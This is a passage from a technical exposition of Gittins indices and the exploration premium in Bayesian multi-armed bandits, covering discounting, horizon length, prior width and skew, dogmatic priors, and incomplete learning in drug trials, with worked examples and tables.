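At γ = 0.9, a drug that has failed the only patient who took it is worth as much to the learner as a drug known to cure half of all patients, although the learner expects it to cure only a third. After four failures in a row, the premium is smaller but still about half of the expected reward.

The published tables stop at γ = 0.9, but for γ = 0.99 we can bound the index without running the full calculation. Edwards's code, *R/bmab.R*, starts its search between two bounds that are quick to compute. The lower bound assumes that the learner makes its final choice after one more result, and the upper bound assumes that a single play reveals the arm's true rate. For an untried arm, the bounds are 0.66 and 0.91.

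Slightly longer calculations bring these limits closer together. By the ratio form, any stopping rule gives a lower limit. Stopping at the first failure if it comes in the first four plays, and otherwise at the second failure, gives 0.825. For an upper limit, suppose somebody tells the learner the arm's true success rate the first time it fails. By Good's theorem, free information cannot make the learner worse off, so the indifference payment in this easier problem is at least as high as the index. That payment is just under 0.888. The premium on an untried arm at γ = 0.99 is therefore between 0.32 and 0.39, compared with 0.20 at γ = 0.9.

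### Pandora's box

The premium is easiest to see in a problem where learning and reward are completely separate. In the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman posed and solved, an agent faces several closed boxes. Opening a box costs a known amount and reveals the prize inside. The agent can open as many boxes as it likes, in any order, but keeps only one prize. The problem has no discounting, which Scully and Terenin's version of the theorem allows because each box reaches a final state once the agent takes its prize.

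In their example, the agent already has a prize of 10 in hand. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Each costs 1 to open. Taken alone, box 1 has an expected value of 7 − 1 = 6, and box 2 has 3.6 − 1 = 2.6. Both are below 10, so an agent that compared expected values would keep the 10 and open neither.

That comparison leaves out the agent's option to take the 10 after opening a box. If the agent opens box 1 and then stops, it ends up with 14 half the time and 10 otherwise, so it expects 12 − 1 = 11. If it opens box 2 and then stops, it expects 11.6 − 1 = 10.6. An agent that looks only one step ahead would open box 1 first, because the expected gain is 1, compared with 0.6 for box 2.

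This is correct for an agent that can open only one box. If the agent can open both, it still has 10 when the first box is empty, and opening the other is still worthwhile. Opening box 1 first gains 1 on average, plus 0.6 in the half of cases where box 1 is empty, which brings the expected total to 11.3. Opening box 2 first gains 0.6 on average, plus 1 in the four-fifths of cases where box 2 is empty, which brings the expected total to 11.4.

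We can see where the difference comes from by listing what the boxes might contain. Each entry is the agent's payoff minus the cost of opening boxes.

| Contents | Probability | Box 1 first | Box 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both empty | 0.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Only box 1 has a prize | 0.4 | 13 | 12 |
| Only box 2 has a prize | 0.1 | 16 | 17 |
| Both have prizes | 0.1 | 13 | 17 |
| Expected | | 11.3 | 11.4 |

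Opening box 1 first is more likely to save the cost of a second opening. But when both boxes have prizes, the agent finds the 14, stops, and never finds the 18. Stopping is the right decision, because opening box 2 would then add only 4/5 to the expected prize and would cost 1. One-step lookahead doesn't account for the missed 18 because it values each box as though the agent would stop immediately after opening it.

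The index of a box is the amount in hand at which the agent would be indifferent between opening the box and stopping. For box 1 it solves (14 − g)/2 = 1, so g = 12. For box 2 it solves (18 − g)/5 = 1, so g = 13. Neither index depends on the 10 the agent started with or on what is in the other box. The agent should open boxes in descending order of index and stop when the amount in hand exceeds the index of every closed box. It therefore opens box 2 first, despite its lower expected value and smaller immediate gain. With 12 in hand, box 1 is no longer worth opening, while box 2 still offers an expected gain of 0.2.

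The loss from looking one step ahead is only 0.1 here, but Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other instances. They also note that the index rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal if the agent may take a box without opening it, because each closed box then offers two possible actions instead of one. The guarantee also fails if the prizes are correlated.

Scully and Terenin argue that comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent sure one remains a good way to design decision rules even where the optimality theorem fails, and a recent application to testing language models supports this view. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) treats each combination of model, prompt and settings as an arm, and each paid test on a batch of benchmark questions as a play. The method computes the indices in advance,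 tests the combination with the highest index next, and can recommend one at any time. The theorem covers only a version of the problem in which the tester must finish testing a combination before recommending it, which isn't required in practice. On four standard benchmarks, the method often found a combination almost as good as the best one for 1 to 2 per cent of the cost of testing everything.

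## How do discounting and horizon length set the size of the premium?

The Gittins index of an untried success-or-failure arm exceeds its expected reward by 0.059 at γ = 0.5 and by 0.203 at γ = 0.9. These values come from a computer search, so we can't infer from them how fast the premium grows in general. The premium has an exact formula for one simple kind of arm, and that premium is also an upper limit for noisier arms with the same prior.

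### An arm that one play reveals

Suppose an arm pays a fixed amount that the learner doesn't know. The learner's prior is uniform between m − w and m + w, so it expects m, and a single play reveals the true amount. The learner compares the arm with a sure payment of m + x per round, over H rounds that count equally.

If the learner plays the arm once, it expects to lose x in that round. In each of the other H − 1 rounds, it takes the better of the arm and the payment, so it gains the arm's excess over the payment, or nothing if there is no excess. The learner is indifferent when x = (H − 1)g, where g is the average of this gain over the prior.

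The arm beats the payment with probability (w − x)/2w, and when it does, it beats it by (w − x)/2 on average. So g = (w − x)²/4w, and the condition becomes 4wx = (H − 1)(w − x)². The solution between 0 and w is

x = w(√H − 1)/(√H + 1).

| Rounds (H) | Equivalent γ | Premium as a share of w | Chance that the arm beats the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
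| 100 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

For example, a commuter knows one road to work and has just heard of another. The new road always takes the same time, which the commuter thinks is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 40 minutes. With 100 journeys to go, the premium is 0.82 of the 10-minute half-range, or 8.2 minutes, so the commuter should try the new road even if the old one takes only 22 minutes. In that case, the first trip on the new road would take eight minutes longer on average. The new road has only a one in ten chance of being faster, but if it is, it would save an average of one minute on each of the remaining 99 journeys. The expected saving is therefore 9.9 minutes, which is more than the eight minutes lost on the first trip.

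The first few rounds add the most to the premium. Lengthening the horizon from one round to ten raises the premium to about half of w, the next 90 rounds add 0.30w, and the 900 after that add 0.12w. The premium can never reach w, because no learner would refuse a guaranteed reward as high as the arm's best possible reward.

Playing this arm is like opening one of the boxes in Scully and Terenin's example at a cost of x, except that the learner collects the gain H − 1 times. The gain in each remaining round therefore has to cover only x/(H − 1), which shrinks as the horizon grows.

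### Discount factors as horizons

Under discounting, the rounds after the first have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). This sum replaces H − 1 in the indifference condition, and the two are equal when H = 1/(1 − γ). If one play reveals an arm's true mean reward, a discount factor and a horizon matched in this way give exactly the same premium.

Farias and Gutin (2022), in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, write the discounted condition as λ = E[R] + γE[(λ − R)⁺], where λ is the indifference payment, R is the arm's true average reward, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. They use λ as a quick substitute for the Gittins index of a noisy arm. The formula assumes that one play reveals R, which is free extra information, so by Good's theorem λ is never below the true index. They tighten this upper bound by delaying the revelation until the Kth play, and prove that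 the bound falls to the true index as K grows.

For a noisy arm, the match between γ and H is only approximate, because the learner may need several plays to decide. The table below gives the premium on an untried success-or-failure arm with a uniform prior. The first column of premiums comes from working backwards from the last round, as in the three-round example. The last column uses the formula above with w = 1/2.

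| Rounds | Premium, finite horizon | Premium, discounting with γ = 1 − 1/H | Premium if one play revealed the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.121 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.260 |

The discounted learner's premium is slightly higher in each comparison because its horizon stays the same after every play, while a finite-horizon learner has one round fewer in which to use what it finds out. The difference is at most 0.005 in the table, so 1/(1 − γ) is a good guide to the length of the horizon even when the arm is noisy.

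### Normal priors

A uniform prior has a highest possible value, which limits the premium. A normal prior has none, so the premium on an arm with a normal prior keeps growing as the horizon lengthens, though very slowly. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves that for an arm with prior mean μ and prior standard deviation σ, the Gittins index is

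μ + σΦ⁻¹(γ), plus an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(γ) with probability γ. The index of a very patient learner is therefore close to the value that the arm's true mean has a 1 − γ chance of exceeding. For γ near 1, Φ⁻¹(γ) is close to √(2 log(1/(1 − γ))), with natural logarithms, so the premium grows like σ times the square root of the logarithm of the horizon.

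The proof traps the index between two simpler learners. We can take μ = 0 and σ = 1.

Russo gets the upper limit by assuming that the learner is told the arm's true mean after one play. That learner is indifferent at the payment z satisfying z = γ/(1 − γ) · g, where g is again the average excess of the arm over the payment. For a normal prior, g is at most φ(z), the height of the normal curve at z, which falls as e^(−z²/2). Making the horizon ten times as long multiplies γ/(1 − γ) by about ten, so z²/2 can rise by only about log 10 before the two sides balance again.

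Russo gets the lower limit from a learner that plays the arm L times regardless of the results, then either leaves or stays for good. This rule is not optimal, so its indifference payment is at most the index. Russo sets L to the noise variance times the square of log(1/(1 − γ)), rounded up. With unit noise, that is 22 plays at γ = 0.99 and 191 plays at an effective horizon of a million rounds. As γ approaches 1, the trial takes up a vanishing share of the horizon but still removes nearly all the uncertainty about the arm, and the limits from both learners approach √(2 log(1/(1 − γ))).

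The theorem gives the correct growth rate but overstates the premium at any horizon a learner is likely to face. If one play reveals the arm's mean reward, we can solve for the premium exactly using g = φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z)), where Φ(z) is the share of the normal distribution below z. This premium is an upper limit for any noisy arm with the same normal prior. The table gives all values in units of σ.

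| γ | Effective horizon | Exact premium, one play reveals the arm | Φ⁻¹(γ) | √(2 log(1/(1 − γ))) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.28 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 2.15 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.72 | 2.33 | 3.03 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.44 | 3.09 | 3.72 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 4.12 | 4.75 | 5.26 |

At γ = 0.99, the quantile is 0.6σ above the highest premium that any arm with this prior could have. The gap is just as wide at a horizon of a million rounds and still about 0.45σ at 10²⁵. The error term vanishes, but too slowly to help in practice. Russo warns that the equivalence holds only as the effective horizon grows, and that a rule based on upper confidence bounds can explore wastefully if the noise is large relative to the horizon.

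### Noisy arms and the square root of the horizon

Russo's theorem simplifies a result that Fu Chang and Tze Leung Lai published in 1987. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* (Yao, 2006) describes their approach. Chang and Lai replaced separate plays with a continuous flow of noisy reward, which the learner may leave at any instant. In this version, the premium divided by σ depends only on s, the prior variance divided by the noise variance and multiplied by 1/(−log γ). When γ is near 1, 1/(−log γ) is almost equal to the effective horizon.

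When s is large, Chang and Lai's formula for the premium is σ√(2 log s − log log s − log 16π), whose leading term agrees with Russo's. When s is small, the premium is close to σ√(s/2), which Yao credits to John Bather. The premium therefore grows with the square root of the horizon while the horizon is short relative to the noise, then slows to growing with the square root of the horizon's logarithm.

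The exact indices that Yao reproduces from John Gittins's 1989 book show the same pattern. When the effective horizon goes from 10 rounds to 100, the premium grows by a factor of 1.9 for an arm whose value one play reveals. For an arm with ten results (unit noise and a posterior variance of 1/10), it grows by a factor of 2.7, from 0.131 to 0.353. For an arm with a thousand results, it grows by a factor of about 4, from 0.0016 to 0.0063. The premium on a well-tested arm is tiny, but it grows by the largest factor as the horizon lengthens.

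In 2002, Monica Brezzi and Lai fitted a closed formula to the continuous version, with five pieces for different ranges of s. The formula is inaccurate in the middle of the range. For the arm with ten results at γ = 0.99, s is about 10 and the formula gives a premium of 0.59σ, while the exact value is 1.12σ. Yao proves that the continuous-time index is always higher than the true one, because a learner that must finish each play has less freedom to stop. An accurate fit to the continuous-time index would therefore give a premium above 1.12σ, so the error must come from the fit.

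Yao also derives a correction for plays being discrete, which subtracts 0.583σ²/√(1 + σ²) from the premium when the noise variance is 1. It works well for arms with many results. With a thousand results at γ = 0.9, the uncorrected formula gives a premium of 0.0022 and the corrected one gives 0.0016, which matches the exact value to four decimal places.

### As the last round approaches

A learner with a fixed number of rounds has its own version of the index. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, describes it as the price worth paying per play for the right to play an arm at most r times, where r is the number of rounds left. Lattimore bounds this finite-horizon index for normal rewards with unit noise. With m rounds left, write the premium as σ√(2 log β). Then, for some constant c,

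c · min{m/(log m)^(3/2), mσ²/(log mσ²)^(1/2)} ≤ β ≤ m/(log m)^(3/2),

where any logarithm below 1 counts as 1. The upper bound compares the learner with one that plays a good arm in all m rounds and a bad arm only once, which is close to what a learner does when one play reveals the arm. At m = 100 it limits the premium to 2.15σ, already below the quantile's 2.33σ.

The lower bound comes from an explicit stopping rule in which the learner plays a minimum number of times, then stops once an upper confidence bound on the arm's mean falls below the payment. When the noise is large relative to the prior, the expression containing σ² is the smaller of the two inside the minimum. Lattimore doesn't derive the value of c, but finds that c = 1/4 gives an excellent approximation to the index. For an arm with a posterior variance of 1/10 and 100 rounds left, that value gives a premium of 1.0σ, close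 to the 1.12σ at γ = 0.99.

Because m is the number of rounds left, the premium shrinks as the end approaches, even if the learner finds out nothing more about the arm. UCB's bonus grows in the same situation. Kaufmann shows that, when many rounds remain, the finite-horizon index behaves like an upper confidence bound with log((T − t)/N) in place of log t, where T is the horizon, t is the current round and N is the number of times the learner has played the arm. The table follows an arm with ten results and unit noise through a problem of 1,000 rounds, with UCB's constant α set to 2.

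| Round | UCB bonus | Approximate finite-horizon premium |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| 900 | 1.17 | 0.68 |
| 980 | 1.17 | 0.37 |

The approximation breaks down in the last few rounds, but the exact premium is easy to compute there. It is 0.026 with two rounds left and zero in the last round, while the UCB bonus stays at about 1.17. Lattimore attributes part of the finite-horizon index's strong practical performance to this decline in the premium. In one of Kaufmann's simulations, with two arms that succeed 5 and 15 per cent of the time and a horizon of 1,000 rounds, the index rule lost significantly less reward than UCB-type rules and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a random value from each arm's posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw.

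### Why a finite horizon breaks the index theorem

The finite-horizon index gives the exact premium when the alternative is a sure payment, but it doesn't always identify the best arm when the alternatives are also uncertain. Lattimore gives an example with two rounds and two arms with normal priors and unit noise. The wide arm has mean 0 and prior variance 1, and the narrow arm has mean ν and prior variance 1/2.

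With two rounds, an arm's premium is 0.276 times the standard deviation of the change in its posterior mean after one result. The premium is 0.195 for the wide arm and 0.113 for the narrow one. The index rule therefore starts with the narrow arm if ν is above 0.082, the difference between the premiums, but the Bayes-optimal learner does so only if ν is above 0.116.

Suppose that ν is 0.1. The index rule plays the narrow arm first, because its index is 0.213 and the wide arm's is 0.195. We can check this choice by adding up the two rounds:

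- **Wide arm first.** The learner expects 0 in the first round. In the second it takes the better of the wide arm's new mean and the narrow arm's 0.1, which is worth 0.335 on average. The total is 0.335.
- **Narrow arm first.** The learner expects 0.1 in the first round. In the second it takes the better of the narrow arm's new mean and the wide arm's 0, which is worth 0.218 on average. The total is 0.318.

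The index rule loses 0.017, or about 5 per cent of the total, because it uses the wrong fallback for the second round. The wide arm's index of 0.195 is calculated as if the learner could fall back on a sure payment of 0.195 after a bad result. The real fallback is the narrow arm, which is worth only its mean of 0.1 in the last round because its premium has gone. With this worse fallback, a good result from the wide arm is worth more, and the expected gain from trying that arm rises from 0.195 to 0.235. The same correction raises the narrow arm's expected gain only from 0.113 to 0.118.

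Under geometric discounting this problem doesn't arise, because the fallback arm keeps its index while the learner leaves it alone.

The index rule usually loses little compared with the optimal plan. Kaufmann simulated a million problems with two success-or-failure arms and uniform priors, and found that the rule did nearly as well as the optimal plan at every horizon up to 70 rounds. Lattimore found their performance almost indistinguishable for two normal arms and short horizons. Rules that account for the horizon can also be much simpler than the index. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) reports that greedy rules, with regularisation tuned to the number of rounds, matched or beat Thompson sampling and Farias and Gutin's index across a wide range of horizons.

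Exact results for finite horizons are still hard to prove. Under geometric discounting, a learner choosing between two normal arms with equal noise should start with the arm that has the higher mean if it also has the wider prior. In 2006, Yao conjectured that the same holds for a finite horizon, and noted that Berry's similar 1972 conjecture for success-or-failure arms was still open.

### When the learner does not know the horizon

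Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt showed in their 1985 book on bandit problems, which Lattimore cites, that the index rule is optimal in general only under geometric discounting. Other ways of weighting the future are also natural. A learner that doesn't know how long a problem will last should weight each round by the probability that the problem gets that far. These weights are geometric if the problem has the same chance of ending after every round. Lattimore suggests that a power law would be a more natural prior on the horizon but would make the analysis much harder.

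Suppose the learner faces the arm that one play reveals, and the probability that the problem lasts at least k rounds is 1/k². The longer the problem has already lasted, the longer the learner expects it to continue. The learner expects 1.6 rounds at the start, 10.5 more at round 10, and 100.5 more at round 100, counting the current round.

This also gives the learner a reason to wait. The problem has only one chance in four of reaching round 2, so putting off the trial from round 1 to round 2 cuts its expected sacrifice to a quarter. Waiting saves three quarters of x and gives up a quarter of g, the gain the learner would have had in round 2, so the learner is indifferent when x = g/3. With a uniform prior, the premium is then 0.07w, compared with 0.12w from the formula for a fixed horizon of 1.6 rounds. If the arm is still untried later, the same comparison gives a premium of 0.41w at round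 10 and 0.75w at round 100. An idle arm therefore becomes more attractive as time passes, whereas under a finite horizon it becomes less attractive, and the index theorem fails in both cases.

Under geometric discounting, waiting a round to try the arm saves (1 − γ)x and gives up γg. The learner is indifferent between waiting and trying the arm now when x = γg/(1 − γ). At that same x, it is also indifferent between trying the arm now and never trying it, so waiting is never better than both.

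With a constant discount factor, a learner whose problem doesn't end can settle on the worse arm for ever. Suppose γ = 0.9, a known arm gives a reward of 0.6, and an untried arm in fact succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The untried arm's index is 0.703, so the learner tries it. But if the first play fails, which happens one time in ten, the index falls to 0.5 and the learner plays the known arm for ever, losing 0.3 per round on average. Under its own discounting this is the right choice, since the lost rewards are mostly far in the future. But the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and Farias and Gutin prove that any fixed discount factor can lead to losses of this kind.

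Farias and Gutin therefore let the discount factor rise, using γ = 1 − 1/t in round t. The effective horizon is then t, as if the learner always expected the problem to continue for as long as it had already lasted. The premium on a neglected arm grows until the learner tries the arm again, much like UCB's bonus. For success-or-failure arms with uniform priors, they prove that the total loss of their rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the slowest rate any consistently good rule can achieve.

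## How does the width of the prior set the size of the premium?

For a fixed horizon, the premium depends on what the learner believes about the arm. Gittins and Wang proved that if two arms have the same expected reward, the arm with the more uncertain reward rate has the larger premium. Their proof covers arms with success-or-failure rewards and arms with normally distributed rewards, both under geometric discounting.

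If the expected reward stays the same, the index falls as the prior's weight, τ, rises. This holds for a success-or-failure arm with prior Beta(τs, τ(1 − s)), where s is the expected success rate and τ is the number of results the learner imagines having already seen. It also holds for a normal arm with unit noise and a prior with mean μ and variance 1/τ. At γ = 0.9 and s = 1/2, the premium is 0.203 for τ = 2 (the uniform prior), 0.068 for τ = 10 and 0.037 for τ = 20.

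A wider prior gives a larger premium because each result moves the estimate further. One success raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 if τ = 2, but only to 6/11 if τ = 10. As τ approaches 0, the arm becomes more like the coin that has either two heads or two tails, and its premium approaches 0.409. This is the largest premium possible at γ = 0.9 for a success-or-failure arm with an expected rate of 1/2.

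Yu extended the result to a broad family of reward distributions that also includes the exponential and Poisson. Making an arm's prior heavier never raises the best expected total reward, for any non-negative weights on the rounds. If the weights are regular, it never raises the indifference payment either. Yu's companion paper, *Prior Ordering and Monotonicity in Dirichlet Bandits* (2011), proves the same for arms whose whole reward distribution is unknown, not just its mean.

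### Width against noise

For normal arms, changing the units of reward separates the effect of the prior from the effect of the noise. If all rewards are measured in multiples of the prior's standard deviation σ, the best plan stays the same. The index therefore has the form

μ + σ · h(γ, v/σ²),

where v is the noise variance and h is a function of only two numbers, the discount factor and the ratio of noise variance to prior variance. With just two rounds that count equally, h has a simple formula, 0.276/√(1 + v/σ²). For discounted problems, the values come from the exact indices that Yao reproduces from Gittins, except in the first row, which is the case where one play reveals the arm.

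| Noise variance ÷ prior variance | h at γ = 0.5 | h at γ = 0.9 | h at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Noise shrinks the premium because the learner needs more plays to learn whether the arm is good, so it has fewer rounds left to use that knowledge. At γ = 0.9, noise removes more than four fifths of the premium when its variance is 100 times the prior variance.

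Yao uses the garbling argument to prove that noise can never raise the index, since a learner with clean rewards could add noise to them. The Gittins and Wang result for normal arms then follows from the formula. Widening the prior lowers the ratio v/σ², so h rises or stays the same, and the premium σ · h grows at least in proportion to σ. Without noise, doubling the width exactly doubles the premium. When v is much larger than σ², h is nearly proportional to σ, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the premium.

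An arm with a wider prior can have a smaller premium if its rewards are noisier. At γ = 0.9, an arm with a prior width of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 10 has a premium of 0.16, while an arm with a prior width of 0.2 and no noise has a premium of 0.18. Yao shows that the arm with the wider prior has at least as large a premium if its ratio of prior variance to noise variance is also at least as high as the other arm's.

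Lim and Kim's *Approximating the Gittins Index for a Bayesian Bandit* gives an example in which an arm's prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5, single rewards have a standard deviation of 15, and the alternative gives a reward of 2 per round. The arm has about a one in five chance of being better than the alternative, and the learner can find out within about 1,000 rounds. The noise ratio is 36. At γ = 0.9, interpolating in Gittins's table gives a premium of about 0.6, so the learner chooses the alternative. Without noise, the premium would be 2.25 and the learner would try the arm. At γ = 0.99, the noisy arm's premium is close to 2, so the two options are nearly equal in value.

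On success-or-failure arms, the noise can't be set independently of the prior. If the expected success rate is s, a single reward has variance s(1 − s) whatever the prior. This variance is the sum of the prior variance and the average noise variance, so for a given s, a wider prior always means less noise on average. This is one reason the premium on these arms falls so quickly as τ rises.

### Why the upper tail matters

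Two priors can have the same mean and width and still produce very different premiums. Suppose an angler is considering two unfamiliar lakes, each with a fixed daily catch. The first lake has a one in ten chance of giving 19 kilograms a day and otherwise gives 9. The second has a nine in ten chance of giving 11 and otherwise gives 1. Both have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, but the first lake's unlikely catch is far above the mean, while the second's is far below it.

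One visit reveals a lake, so the premium x solves

x = γ/(1 − γ) · E[(average reward − payment)⁺], with a payment of 10 + x.

At γ = 0.9, the first factor is 9. For the first lake, x = 9 · 0.1 · (9 − x), so x = 4.26. For the second, x = 9 · 0.9 · (1 − x), so x = 0.89.

| Prior on the daily catch (mean 10, standard deviation 3) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually 9, sometimes 19 | 0.82 | 4.26 | 8.17 |
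| Normal | 0.83 | 2.70 | 5.16 |
| Usually 11, sometimes 1 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The two unfamiliar lakes offer the same expected gain over a familiar lake that gives exactly 10 kilograms, because 0.1 · 9 and 0.9 · 1 are both 0.9. Under any prior, the expected gain above the mean equals the expected loss below it. The skew matters only when the familiar lake gives more than the mean, and it must give well above the mean before a patient learner is indifferent between it and an unfamiliar lake. If it gives 11 kilograms, the second lake cannot do better, while the first still has a one in ten chance of giving 8 kilograms more. However bad a lake is, the angler loses little by trying it, because one visit is enough to rule it out.

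An option with a narrower prior can therefore have a larger premium. A third lake that gives 8 or 12 with equal probability has a standard deviation of only 2, but its premium at γ = 0.9 is 1.64, nearly twice that of the second lake.

The effect also appears in noisy arms. After one failure, an arm that began with a uniform prior has an expected success rate of 1/3 and a tail towards high rates. After one success, its posterior is the mirror image, with the same standard deviation and a tail towards low rates. The premium is about a tenth larger after the failure than after the success at γ = 0.5, and a quarter larger at γ = 0.9.

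When one play fully reveals an arm, the condition above implies that a prior has at least as large a premium as another with the same mean if its expected excess over the payment is at least as large at every payment. This ordering is called the convex order, and it never ranks two different priors with the same variance. Herschkorn conjectured in 1997 that the convex order also ranks the indifference payments of success-or-failure arms, where one play reveals little. Yu proved this under a stronger condition, that the logarithm of the ratio of the narrower prior's density to the wider one's is concave, and left the conjecture open. For normal arms, Yu's proof also requires one of the two priors to be normal.

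### Priors that keep the learner away

The second lake's premium stays below 1 no matter how patient the angler is, for the same reason that the premium under a uniform prior stays below the prior's half-width. If the alternative gives a higher reward than the largest average the prior allows, the learner never tries the arm, so it never finds out whether the prior was wrong.

A normal prior gives some probability to arbitrarily high average rewards, so a learner with a long enough horizon will try any arm, but that horizon may have to be very long. Suppose a sure option gives 0.5 per round and an arm's true average reward is 1, but the learner's prior on that average is normal with mean 0. The table shows how many rounds the learner must have left for the arm to be worth trying, if one play would reveal its average reward.

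| Prior standard deviation | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 1,250 |
| 0.1 | 94 million |

Noise can only increase these numbers. With a prior width of 0.1 and a million rounds to play, the learner takes the payment every time and loses half a unit of reward per round.

Lattimore contrasts this with prediction, where data soon outweigh a bad prior. If the learner in the last row saw the arm's rewards whatever it chose, about 100 of them would raise its estimate from 0 to 0.5, even with unit noise. In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the rewards of the arms it chooses, and the bad prior stops it from gathering the data that would correct its estimate. Lattimore proves that, for any normal prior with positive variance, the loss of the finite-horizon index rule eventually grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. But the loss over a realistic horizon may be much worse.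 A prior that makes the loss unusually small when one arm is best must also make it larger when another is.

Once an arm can have lasting consequences, a prior can block exploration even if it rules nothing out. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, a theoretical Bayes-optimal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives a positive prior probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. They call their construction the dogmatic prior. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of the proof that works as follows:

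1. Choose any computable policy, such as always taking the same road, and a small number ε. Rewards are scaled so that the best possible total is 1.
2. For each environment, add a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy, and pays nothing for ever after the first deviation.
3. Move a share 1 − ε of each environment's prior probability to its twin.

While the agent follows the policy, an environment and its twin predict the same observations, so nothing the agent sees shifts its belief from one to the other. Deviating is worth at most ε, because with probability 1 − ε it ends all reward. Following the policy is therefore the only optimal choice as long as its expected reward is more than ε. With a finite horizon, every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal under some prior of this kind.

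The prior blocks exploration because the learner believes that it can't go back. Suppose an arm pays 1 in every round with probability ε = 0.01 and otherwise pays nothing, and the discount factor is γ = 0.99. If the learner can return to a sure payment after a bad result, it should try the arm when that payment is at most 0.50 per round. If a bad result also ends the sure payment, it should try the arm only when the payment is at most 0.01, the arm's expected reward. The premium is then zero, even though the learner is just as uncertain about the arm.

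*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the dogmatic prior as a reason why AIXI may never come to act optimally, and notes that adding exploration such as Thompson sampling eases the problem. Leike proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the optimal policy. Because the original environments keep a share ε of the agent's belief, Thompson sampling sometimes draws one of them and deviates, even though deviating has a lower expected reward under the agent's own prior. The remedy therefore gives up exact maximisation of expected reward, which is the source of the premium.

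### Settling on the worse arm for ever

A discounted learner can settle on the worse arm even with a sensible prior, as the earlier example of an untried arm that fails on its first play showed. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild showed that a seller who tries out a few possible prices, choosing optimally throughout, may never find the most profitable one. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a general version with discounting. They found that beliefs always converge, but not necessarily to the truth, and that in some problems it is optimal to stop learning before reaching the truth. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, showed that discounting leads to incomplete learning in bandit problems where the Gittins index rule is optimal.

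In *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, Smith and Villar (2017) plot the premium for normal rewards against the number of results and find that it falls very quickly at every discount factor. An arm with an unlucky start therefore loses its premium as its estimated reward drops. Once its index falls below the value of a known alternative, the learner leaves it for good.

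Suppose a standard drug cures 60 per cent of patients, a new drug in fact cures 70 per cent, and the doctor has a uniform prior on the new drug's cure rate and γ = 0.75. The indices come from Gittins's 1979 table, which *Gittens Index* (2019) reprints. The new drug starts at 0.621, so the doctor tries it. The doctor then gives it up in any of these cases:

| Results of the new drug | Index afterwards | Probability |
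|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.426 | 0.3 |
| Success, failure | 0.576 | 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21 |
| Success, success, failure, failure | 0.555 | 0.7² · 0.3² = 0.044 |

The doctor settles on the worse drug for ever with a probability of at least 55 per cent, and longer sequences of results add a little to that figure. If the new drug cured 90 per cent of patients, the same three cases would still have a combined probability of 20 per cent. At γ = 0.9, a first failure is still enough to make the doctor switch, so the doctor abandons the 70 per cent drug at least 30 per cent of the time. More patience reduces this probability, but it stays above zero for any fixed γ below 1, because enough failures in a row will always push the index below 0.6 and any finite run of failures can happen.

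For normal rewards, we can also calculate the probability the learner assigns to the arm being better than the payment when it leaves the arm. At the point of indifference, the payment is h posterior standard deviations above the arm's estimated mean, so this probability is 1 − Φ(h). Starting from a flat prior with unit noise, an arm with n results has a noise ratio of n, so the table for normal arms gives h.

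| Results seen | Chance that the abandoned arm is better, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

A learner that gives up on an arm after 1,000 results does so when the odds that the arm is the better option are still nearly even. This is reasonable because by then the two options are probably so close that choosing the worse one loses almost no reward. Early mistakes can lose much more, because the estimate is still rough and the true gap may be large.

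When the alternative is known, these mistakes run in only one direction. A learner that keeps playing the uncertain arm goes on learning about it and will eventually leave if the arm is worse, but once it leaves it gets no more evidence, so an estimate that bad luck made too low stays too low. Smith and Villar report this bias in earlier simulations of two-armed trials with success-or-failure results. The Gittins index rule produced estimates that were too low, most of all for the inferior treatment, which it was more likely to drop early. The rule also had far less statistical power than a randomised trial with the same number of patients. Smith and Villar think the case for such designs is strongest in rare diseases, where the patients in the trial are a large share of everyone who will ever need the treatment.

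## What happens when actions also change the world?

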